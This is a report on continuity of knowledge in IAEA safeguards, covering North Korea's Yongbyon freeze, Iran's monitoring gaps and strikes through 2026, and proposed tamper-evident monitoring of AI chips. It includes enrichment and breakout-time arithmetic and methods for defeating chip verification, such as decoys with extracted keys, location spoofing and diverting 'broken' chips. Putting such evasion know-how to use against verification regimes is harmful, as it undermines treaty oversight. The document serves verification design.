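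The freeze covered five facilities. Siegfried Hecker, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, later visited Yongbyon and testified to the US Senate. Several details in the table come from his testimony, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004). The reprocessing capacity comes from the Nautilus Institute's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*.

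| Facility | Condition or capacity before the freeze | What had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe reactor | Could produce about 6 kg of plutonium a year | Refuelling and operation |
| Radiochemical Laboratory, a reprocessing plant | Could separate 60–70 kg of plutonium a year | Reprocessing |
| Fuel rod fabrication plant | Had made fuel containing about 100 tonnes of uranium a year | Fuel production |
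| 50 MWe reactor | Within a year of completion, according to North Korea | Construction |
| 200 MWe reactor at Taechon | Under construction | Construction |

A research reactor, two small experimental assemblies, a fuel store and one other location stayed outside the freeze but under ordinary safeguards.

The agreement postponed the question of the missing plutonium. Under the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994), North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement only after a "significant portion" of the light-water reactor project was complete, but before key nuclear components arrived.

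At the Security Council's request, the agency kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously. According to an IAEA account, they usually worked in pairs and had 15 cameras recording around the clock. They normally announced each day's visits the evening before, but could make surprise inspections within an hour. They photographed the facilities so they could detect later changes, and North Korea had to tell them about maintenance in advance.

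### Canning the spent fuel

The roughly 8,000 rods in the pond were the most urgent concern. Alvarez (2020), who took part on the American side, recalls that securing them was "the first order of business". Albright estimated that the rods held 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg, or roughly two to four significant quantities. They were also corroding, and Albright (1994), in *North Korea's Corroding Fuel*, warned that holes in the magnesium alloy casing could release radioactive material and expose the uranium, which might form a compound that ignites in air. North Korea could then have claimed that it had to reprocess the fuel for safety.

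American and North Korean teams packed the rods into 400 stainless steel canisters, 20 to each, filled the canisters with dry inert gas and returned them to the water. Inspectors had to seal the canisters in their racks under water, so the agency asked for small changes to the rack design. The work began in April 1996 and, according to Hecker, finished in June 2000, more than three years later than the agency had expected.

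While the teams were canning the rods, inspectors took measurements to check that the rods were irradiated fuel. North Korea would not let them measure how much plutonium the rods contained. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), which reproduces the agency's reports, explains that the agency had planned to make the plutonium measurements during the transfer into canisters. Later measurements would be less accurate and might require reopening the canisters.

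This refusal left a large uncertainty about the fuel's plutonium content that seals could not reduce. Albright estimated that the fuel held between 17 and 33 kg, a range of 16 kg, or two significant quantities. If North Korea had later reprocessed all the fuel and handed over 17 kg, inspectors might not have known whether that was all the plutonium.

### What inspectors could not examine

North Korea also refused to let the agency monitor the reprocessing plant's waste tanks or choose where to take samples in the plant. The composition of the waste could show how much plutonium the plant had separated before 1992. Without monitoring, the agency could not verify that nobody moved or diluted the waste.

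The agency therefore asked North Korea to preserve the evidence, including records and information about the waste sites. North Korea wanted to link preservation to progress on the light-water reactors. The two sides held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

The postponement also created a scheduling problem. In September 2000, the agency determined that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's original declaration. To finish before the first key reactor components were due in mid-2005, it had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002. North Korea had not even agreed to discuss the verification work when the freeze ended in December 2002.

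### Did the frozen facilities stay frozen?

The available evidence indicates that the freeze held. The spent fuel rods were still in the pond when North Korea cut the seals in December 2002. When Hecker drove past the 50 MWe reactor in January 2004, its concrete was cracked and its steel heavily corroded. The director of the complex was dismayed by what the freeze had done to the reactor, which suggests that work on it had not secretly continued.

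Coverage was weakest at the reprocessing plant. In 1996, the two sides had still not agreed on equipment for some parts of it, and inspectors relied on short-notice visits instead. But to separate much plutonium there, North Korea would have needed either the known stock of spent fuel, which was under seal in the pond, or fuel from an undeclared source.

Without the freeze, the small reactor could have made 6 kg of plutonium a year, or about 48 kg (six significant quantities) in eight years, in addition to what was already in the pond. Albright wrote in 1994 that the two larger reactors would increase North Korea's capacity more than tenfold.

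The freeze did not cover uranium enrichment, which needs neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret enrichment programme. The agency asked North Korea for clarification but received none. According to the UN *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011), North Korea publicly revealed an enrichment programme in November 2010. The cameras at Yongbyon could not have detected centrifuges in a building that inspectors did not know about.

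### December 2002

After the American announcement, the consortium building the light-water reactors suspended the oil deliveries. North Korea called this a collapse of the agreement. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports what followed almost day by day.

| Date | North Korea's action | The agency's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Asks the agency to remove all seals and cameras, and threatens to act alone | Asks for the equipment to stay and proposes a technical meeting |
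| 14 December | States that the freeze is no business of the agency's | Asks for time to work out which devices ordinary safeguards still require |
| 21 December | Cuts most seals at the 5 MWe reactor and obstructs the surveillance equipment | Sends a list of the devices that must stay |
| 22 December | Cuts all seals and obstructs all cameras at the spent fuel pond | Publicly condemns the action |
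| 23–24 December | Does the same at the reprocessing plant; cuts seals at the fuel fabrication plant | Asks on 26 December to reinstall the equipment |
| 27 December | Orders the inspectors to leave | Replies that safeguards require their presence |
| 31 December | The last two inspectors are due to leave | On-site monitoring ends |

North Korea treated the seals as part of its bargain with the United States, which it considered over. The agency answered that many of them were also used for the safeguards agreement, which remained in force. A seal on the spent fuel, for instance, both showed that the freeze was holding and protected an inventory of nuclear material.

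North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. Before leaving, inspectors collected the severed metal seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras while about a hundred North Koreans watched. The agency therefore had a record of the freeze until North Korea broke it, but no record of what happened afterwards.

On 6 January 2003 the agency's Board of Governors demanded that North Korea let inspectors return. According to PBS NewsHour (2003), the board deplored the removals "in the strongest terms". Later that month, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

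### Warning without prevention

The agency knew about the broken seals on the day North Korea cut them, whereas its usual goal for spent fuel is to detect a diversion within three months. But this was an easy test of the devices' ability to detect tampering, because North Korea had announced its plans nine days earlier and acted in front of inspectors. The devices were probably more useful in the preceding years, when they made it hard for North Korea to use the fuel secretly.

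North Korea later told Hecker that it started reprocessing in mid-January 2003 and finished by the end of June. It gave the plant's capacity as 375 kg of uranium a day. At that rate, 50 tonnes of fuel would take

50,000 / 375 ≈ 133 days

If the fuel held 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, the plant could have separated the first 8 kg in 36 to 43 days, or by late February. Governments would then have had about nine weeks to prevent this after North Korea cut the pond's seals.

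Nobody outside North Korea could check this account. The Congressional Research Service (2004) notes that few believed an earlier claim, in April 2003, that reprocessing was complete. Hecker found that many canisters were missing or open. His hosts let him choose a closed one at random, and it was empty too. He concluded that the rods had left the pond, but he could not confirm that the plant had run in early 2003. His hosts showed him what they said was 200 grams of plutonium metal. The Arms Control Association, summarising his testimony, points out that even if the metal was plutonium, it could have come from an earlier batch.

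North Korea told Hecker that it had mixed the new waste with the waste from 1990. If it did, the mixing damaged evidence the agency had wanted to protect since 1995 and made the older history harder to reconstruct.

People who call the freeze a success judge it by the plutonium North Korea did not make. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* credits the agreement with temporarily freezing plutonium production and placing it under safeguards. It cites Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, on what might have happened without the agreement.

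The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* says the arrangement collapsed abruptly, with nothing in place to limit North Korea's weapons potential. Kim Gye Gwan, North Korea's vice foreign minister, told Hecker's group that the lost time had not benefited the United States and that the outcome had "not been a success for the U.S." He warned that North Korea's arsenal could grow if more time passed.

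These judgements are compatible because inspectors and governments had different tasks. Inspectors had to report whether the facilities were idle and the fuel untouched, which they did, while governments had to decide what to do if that changed. Governments had also received a timely warning in May 1994, when the agency still had days to secure the rods. The United States then sought sanctions, but struggled to overcome Chinese and Japanese opposition. In both cases, North Korea went ahead even though the warning had come before the loss was complete.

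### The second shutdown, 2007 to 2009

Inspectors returned in July 2007, after new negotiations, to monitor a second shutdown at Yongbyon, but they had no continuous record to resume. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) repeats that the agency had been unable to draw any conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities since the end of 2002. New seals and cameras could show that the facilities were idle from then on, but not what had happened to the 8,000 rods. In September 2008, during a dispute over the negotiations, the agency removed its equipment from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request. North Korea let the agency reinstall it in October, but expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

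## Iran since 2021: monitoring stopped, equipment removed, sites attacked

From 2021 to 2026 the IAEA lost track of Iran's nuclear programme in stages. It first lost track of the equipment for enriching uranium, because Iran ended the extra monitoring under a 2015 agreement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors left, and the agency lost track of the uranium as well. Inspectors could recover much of their knowledge of the uranium by measuring it again, but they could not recover a record of how many centrifuges Iran built after the monitoring ended.

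### Recordings that inspectors could not see

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with six powers and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and let the agency monitor activities that its ordinary safeguards agreement did not cover in the same detail. The agency used cameras and seals to monitor the machines that made rotor tubes (the spinning part of a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible joints in some rotors). It also monitored heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment.

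The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments under the deal one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing the last of them, along with its additional protocol.

The agency's cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The arrangement postponed the loss of knowledge, because inspectors could have reviewed the missing months later if the recordings were complete and had valid signatures. But Iran could delete the recordings, and the cameras would run out of memory unless inspectors could service them.

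Inspectors still had access to the declared uranium. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists when the agency last verified each JCPOA commitment. It last verified those on centrifuge manufacturing, heavy water production and ore concentrate in February 2021. It last verified those on the three enrichment plants then in operation, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, between 27 May and 11 June 2025.

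### The Karaj workshop

In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran called it sabotage, blamed Israel and took down the agency's four cameras. Inspectors examined the cameras in September and found one destroyed and another badly damaged. The destroyed camera's storage medium was missing, so part of the record was gone even if Iran kept every other recording.

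That month Iran agreed to let inspectors service their equipment and replace the storage media, but it kept them out of Karaj, citing a security investigation. The agency rejected Iran's suggestion that the saboteurs might have used the cameras. The two sides settled the dispute in December, and the agency installed new cameras. Early in 2022 Iran moved the production to Isfahan.

The agency therefore had no cameras for about six months at a workshop that made some of the most important centrifuge parts. The new cameras could not show what the workshop had produced in that time, and their recordings stayed in Iran too.

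### June 2022: the equipment comes down

In June 2022 the agency's Board of Governors criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing all the equipment the agency had installed for the JCPOA, including 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor at Natanz. Cameras used for the ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in place.

The IAEA says it therefore lost continuity of knowledge of the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, which "it will not be possible to restore". In May 2023 the agency installed new cameras at the Isfahan workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, but Iran kept those recordings too. Even if Iran handed over every surviving recording, the record would still have a gap of almost a year between the old cameras and the new ones. Until June 2025, inspectors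 could count the centrifuges installed at declared plants, but they could not tell whether Iran had made others and stored them elsewhere.

### June 2025: the inspectors leave

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began its attacks that day. The United States attacked three sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended on 24 June.

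The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The attacks hit seven facilities that contained nuclear material and several centrifuge workshops. They destroyed two buildings at Karaj.

On the first day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material from a safeguarded facility. Rauf notes that Iran promised to explain these measures in due time. Without an explanation, the agency cannot assume that the uranium stayed where inspectors last saw it.

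### The last estimate

The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 834.4 kg was in fuel and other forms, and the rest was uranium hexafluoride. The weights below include only the uranium in the hexafluoride.

| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
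| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The last row is the most important:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235, and 265 / 25 ≈ 10.6

The uranium enriched to 60% was less than a twentieth of the stock by weight but contained more than ten significant quantities. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The other 8 kg contained at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the estimate was sound for that day, but it doesn't show what survived the attacks. The agency states in the same report that it cannot provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

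The missing record of centrifuges makes this worse. Before the attacks, Iran had more than 20,000 of them in 125 cascades, groups of centrifuges that work together. At Fordow, five cascades held up to 870 advanced IR-6 centrifuges, or 174 each. Specialists measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Raising one significant quantity from 60% to 90% takes roughly 60 units. If each centrifuge supplied five units a year, a plausible assumption, a cascade of 174 would need

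60 / (174 × 5) ≈ 0.07 years, or about 25 days

This leaves out the time needed to build and start the cascade. Still, 174 centrifuges are less than 1% of the number Iran had installed. A small error in the agency's knowledge of centrifuge production could therefore matter a great deal while the 60% uranium is unaccounted for.

### What satellites showed at Isfahan

Before the attacks, Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. On 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. It asked to inspect the tunnels and measure the uranium. Iran refused, saying the complex had been the target of illegal attacks.

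The images gave the agency good reason to ask for access, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. As hexafluoride, all the 60% uranium would weigh about 650 kg and fill some 130 litres as a solid. Even with its containers, it could fit on a truck, whereas a spent fuel cask weighs around 100 tonnes. If a satellite photographed the entrance once a day and loading took two hours, the chance of a picture during the loading would be

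2 / 24 ≈ 8%

Even a satellite image of a loaded truck would not show whether it held uranium or rubble. Satellites cannot check the seals on containers, which would have shown whether anyone had opened them, or measure the amount and enrichment of the contents.

Estimates of where the uranium is are based on this kind of evidence. According to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, Grossi thought that all the 60% uranium was still at the attacked sites. 24 Chasa's *Поверителен доклад* reports that in March 2026 he said a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels. He may well be right, since moving the uranium would have risked discovery or another attack. But these are judgements about what Iran probably did, and the agency cannot use them to close a material balance.

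The enrichment plant that Iran announced in June 2025 is even harder to locate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) places it inside the same tunnel complex. Diplomats told Reuters they believed this too, but a senior diplomat said the plant's location remained unknown (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The agency does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material.

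### From Cairo to a second round of attacks

In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi nevertheless agreed in Cairo to procedures for inspections and reports that covered all declared facilities and material. Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement by mid-November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board demanded information about the uranium and centrifuges, and Iran terminated the agreement the same day.

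On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after Grossi attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva. The agency stopped its inspections for the second time. The sites bombed in 2025 were already closed to inspectors, so this interruption affected facilities that the first attacks had spared. The agency had counted 13 of these, including a research reactor in Tehran and the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

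Bushehr was the first site to reopen to inspectors, who carried out their regular quarterly inspection and checked the design information there on 1–3 June 2026. This restored some verification, but Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, and verifying it provides no evidence about the uranium enriched to 60%.

### The memorandum of June 2026

For three weeks in mid-2026, it seemed that diplomacy might decide what would happen to the uranium. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's November report, describes a memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. The two sides agreed that a final settlement would deal with the enriched uranium, including by diluting it on site under the agency's supervision.

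Dilution would have reduced the danger and helped fill the gap in the record, because inspectors could have measured each container before its contents were mixed. Diluted to 5% with natural uranium, the full 440.9 kg would have become about 6.1 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. That is about four significant quantities instead of more than ten, with a customary timeliness goal of one year instead of one month.

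On 8 July President Trump declared the memorandum over. Iran accused the United States of breaking it and resuming attacks. The agency repeatedly notified Iran of planned inspections at the Tehran research reactor and a nearby laboratory, but never gained access.

### Can a state suspend safeguards during a war?

On 9 September Iran's ambassador set out its legal position to the Board, relying on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Article 31 requires states to interpret a treaty in the light of other international law. Article 61 covers events that make a treaty impossible to perform, and Article 62 covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Najafi insists that Iran has not suspended its obligations but is "simply unable to perform them". He points out that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors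 because the country was unsafe.

The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, though the agency is willing to discuss security concerns. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States share this legal view. Their joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), adds that the agency sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away from the damaged sites.

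Iran's security concerns are genuine. The United States was still striking military targets in Iran in November. Declaring where the uranium is could help an attacker, which gives a country at war a reason to withhold the declaration.

The argument that cooperation is impossible is weaker where inspectors would not have to enter a dangerous place. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the new enrichment plant's design information in Tehran instead of at the site. Iran could have accepted without letting anyone near a damaged building. It also received inspectors at Bushehr, although it had reported attacks on that site in March and April. Najafi's claim that Iran merely cannot cooperate is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law, in which the state chose to suspend cooperation.

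Najafi blames the loss of continuity of knowledge on the war. The war largely explains how the agency lost track of the uranium in June 2025, though Iran has prolonged that loss by refusing to provide information. But Iran stopped the monitoring of centrifuges, heavy water and ore concentrate more than four years before the attacks, so the war can't explain the loss of knowledge about those.

### Referral and stalemate

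On the day Najafi spoke, the Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* calls it the first such referral in 20 years. Najafi objected that the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram. The Board's case rested on Iran's failure to cooperate and the agency's inability to verify that no diversion had occurred, rather than on proof of diversion.

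Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and October to verify its nuclear material. They also began preparing to verify spent fuel before the operator moves it to a new dry store, probably in 2027. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls the September visit the only one since the 2025 strikes, but the IAEA's account of the June inspection contradicts this.

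The agency's report of 13 November repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and called for "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors. Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). When the Board met on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By December the agency had gone almost 18 months without verifying material that it normally aims to verify every month.

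### What a new baseline could establish

Rauf proposes sorting the recovered uranium by composition and enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security pays more attention to places where Iran might enrich uranium again. It points to the new plant at Isfahan and to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that it considers a possible site for making centrifuge parts, assembling centrifuges or running them. A useful baseline needs to cover both the uranium and these sites, because a complete count of the uranium would soon go out of date if Iran had a working plant that nobody monitored.

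| Subject | Last reliable knowledge | What inspectors could establish | What might stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | June 2025 | Amount and enrichment of what Iran presents | Whether the attacks destroyed the rest or someone removed it |
| Installed centrifuges | June 2025 | How many remain at declared plants | Whether Iran moved any |
| Rotors and bellows | February 2021 | The stock that Iran declares | How many Iran has made since |
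| Heavy water and ore concentrate | February 2021 | The stock that Iran declares | Production and removals since |
| New plant at Isfahan | None | Location, design and contents | Anything that happened before the first visit |

The 60% uranium leaves little room for unexplained losses. One significant quantity is

25 / 265 ≈ 9.4%

of it, or about 42 kg. Hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so a container that broke during the attacks may have left only contaminated rubble. If inspectors recovered 90% of the uranium, they might be unable to tell whether the bombs had scattered the rest or Iran had hidden enough for a weapon. They would have to sample the debris and match surviving containers to the records from before the attacks. Each month of delay gives the remains more time to corrode and Iran more opportunity to clear them away.

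In October 2026 Grossi suggested returning to the Cairo agreement to settle the practical problems. A gradual return could begin with the documents for the new plant and inspections of the undamaged facilities, which pose fewer safety problems than the tunnels. Iran might also agree to bring containers out to a safer place where inspectors could measure and seal them. But the 60% uranium should not be left until last, because the other steps would do little to reduce the main risk.

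## Tamper-evident monitoring of AI hardware

Several research groups have drafted limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for governments to agree on, and some cite nuclear safeguards as evidence that inspectors could verify compliance. Companies train and run the largest AI models in data centres on many thousands of specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. An inspector would want to know where the chips are, whether they are the same ones as on the last visit, and what they have computed.

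After a gap in the record, inspectors could recount the chips, but a recount would not reveal what the chips had been used to compute. The nuclear precedent is therefore much stronger for tracking chips than for tracking their use.

### Proposals since 2023

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties on non-proliferation, on American and Russian missiles, and on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each type of treaty had no known major failures, but earlier, weaker systems did, mostly because they missed undeclared sites. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be ones that states have managed in nuclear verification. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their data.

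Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods. Countries could use some of them, such as satellite images, without each other's cooperation, while others need access to a site or special features in the chips. A violator could get around any single method, for example by building a data centre underground, so they recommend combining several. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that most of the approaches they describe need years of research before they can be used. They add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, since inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

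*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty text. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would register the chips, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Inspectors would be on site continuously at first. If they could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

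The draft cites the IAEA's cameras and seals as precedent, but inspectors mostly use these on containers that stay shut and objects that seldom move. Proposals for monitoring AI hardware rely more on people. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them and found on-site inspectors in seven, tamper-proof cameras in five and verification mechanisms on the chips in four. Their comparison has no separate category for seals.

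### Where the chips are

An AI chip can help to establish its own location, which a container of plutonium cannot do. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds in total means that

distance ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km

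A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. This is only an upper limit, because a slow network can make a nearby chip seem far away. It may also be too coarse to show which side of a border the chip is on.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the method's cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. They rate its effectiveness as high, but note that smugglers could use faster cables to make a chip seem closer, or take control of a server. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours this method, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It is more cautious about the benefit and finds that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

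Both reports are about enforcing American export controls, where a check that makes smuggling more expensive is useful even if some smugglers evade it. A treaty inspector would face a state, which could put far more effort into defeating the check than a smuggler could.

The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot detect diversion from a lorry or a warehouse. Ordinary seals would suit that stage well, because a crate of new chips should stay shut from the factory to the data centre, like a cask of spent fuel on its way to a store.

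### Whether they are the same chips

According to a 2026 American indictment cited by Avellar and Grunewald, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, the AI equivalent of dummy fuel assemblies. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works and examine the stickers for tampering.

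They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of an owner's chips were missing, 45 random requests would have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. Staff would still have to recognise substitute chips with copied serial numbers.

A secret key inside a chip is much harder to copy than a sticker. Nvidia's recent chips use such keys for confidential computing, a feature that protects data from the owner of the machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's memory or on the fast links between GPUs. A later model, the B100, encrypts these too.

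Confidential computing is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that such an attacker might extract the chip's key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. A decoy with the stolen key could then answer the server while the real chip ran somewhere else.

Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by small manufacturing differences instead. In their test, many parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms the fingerprint. The server sends a number, called a seed, that changes the race, so an operator cannot simply replay an old fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale. The random scratches inside a metal cap seal work on the same principle, except that a seal has one pattern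 and a chip can produce a new one for each seed.

The test was run 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs always did (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). This is promising for a first prototype, but the interval allows an error rate of up to 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 mistakes in one check of 100,000 chips. The test also picked the closest match among 24 known GPUs, so it does not show how often an unregistered GPU would pass as one of them.

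Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who made it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of

29 × 100 = 2,900 km

Tee and Happel recognise that an adversary might speed up the calculation or simulate the chip. They have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, power cuts and changes in temperature.

### Enclosures and repairs

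A tamper-detecting enclosure could protect both the key and the chip's connections. TamperSec, the company where Happel works, is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h. Researchers have also tried detecting tampering with radio waves, as in the monitoring of closed rooms. *Anti Tamper Radio System Level Tamper Detection for Computing Systems* (2021) describes an antenna system inside a computer's housing that raises an alarm when the radio pattern changes. If it detected tampering, an enclosure could erase the keys, as some safeguards seals and cameras do.

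Unlike casks, computers need repairs. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72:

100,000 / 72 ≈ 1,389 racks

At an assumed GPU failure rate of 5% a year, staff would open a rack about 14 times a day. The best available figure is much lower. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

| | 0.45% a year (observed) | 5% a year (assumed) |
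|---|---|---|
| GPUs replaced per year | 450 | 5,000 |
| GPUs replaced per day | 1.2 | 13.7 |
| Average time between openings of one rack | 3.1 years | 3.3 months |
| Inspector's time per day, at 30 minutes per repair | 37 minutes | 6.9 hours |

At the observed rate, a seal on a rack would last about as long as some safeguards seals do, and one inspector could attend every repair. This weakens the objection that data centre staff open racks too often for seals to be practical. But the rate is imprecise because it represents fewer than five GPUs a year (0.45% of 1,056). It also leaves out repairs to fans, cables and power supplies, which would also require opening the rack. Sealing each server separately would limit the disruption, and electronic seals could record when staff opened a server.

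An operator could also use repairs to divert working chips by sending them away as broken. At 1.2 replacements a day, this would yield 16 chips in about 13 days. Under the draft agreement, a broken chip therefore counts as working until it is destroyed under supervision. Inspectors would have to check what leaves the repair bench, as they need to at the waste exit of a plutonium plant.

### What the chips have computed

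An intact seal on a server shows that nobody has opened it, but the same hardware can run a permitted program in the morning and a prohibited one in the afternoon. The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit slightly below what the leading models of mid-2025 needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach it, or about 280,000 chip-hours. If 100,000 H100s could work together equally efficiently, they would need

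280,000 / 100,000 = 2.8 hours

A one-night camera failure is harmless in most spent fuel stores, but in AI hardware monitoring it could hide a complete violation. The IAEA's shortest customary timeliness goal is one month.

Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of accountancy for computing. The operator keeps a record of what every chip did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours, of which a prohibited run would use

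280,000 / 72,000,000 ≈ 0.4%

Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the computing. Large reprocessing plants pose a similar difficulty, because a significant quantity of plutonium is a tiny share of their annual throughput.

Computing has one advantage over plutonium processing, because inspectors can repeat part of it. If the operator has saved the program and the data, inspectors can run a sample of the work again and compare the results. Suppose the operator has falsely described 0.4% of the chip-hours. With 575 randomly chosen chip-hours, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

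1 − 0.996⁵⁷⁵ ≈ 90%

Repeating 575 chip-hours takes little computing power. But the saved data must let inspectors repeat one chip's work separately, and the computers that repeat it must not leak the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Inspectors also can't rerun work that the operator never recorded. If the operator declared chips idle, inspectors would need other evidence, such as the chips' electricity use.

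Network traffic could provide independent evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), another version of the paper, this would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used. They would still have to establish whether that use was allowed.

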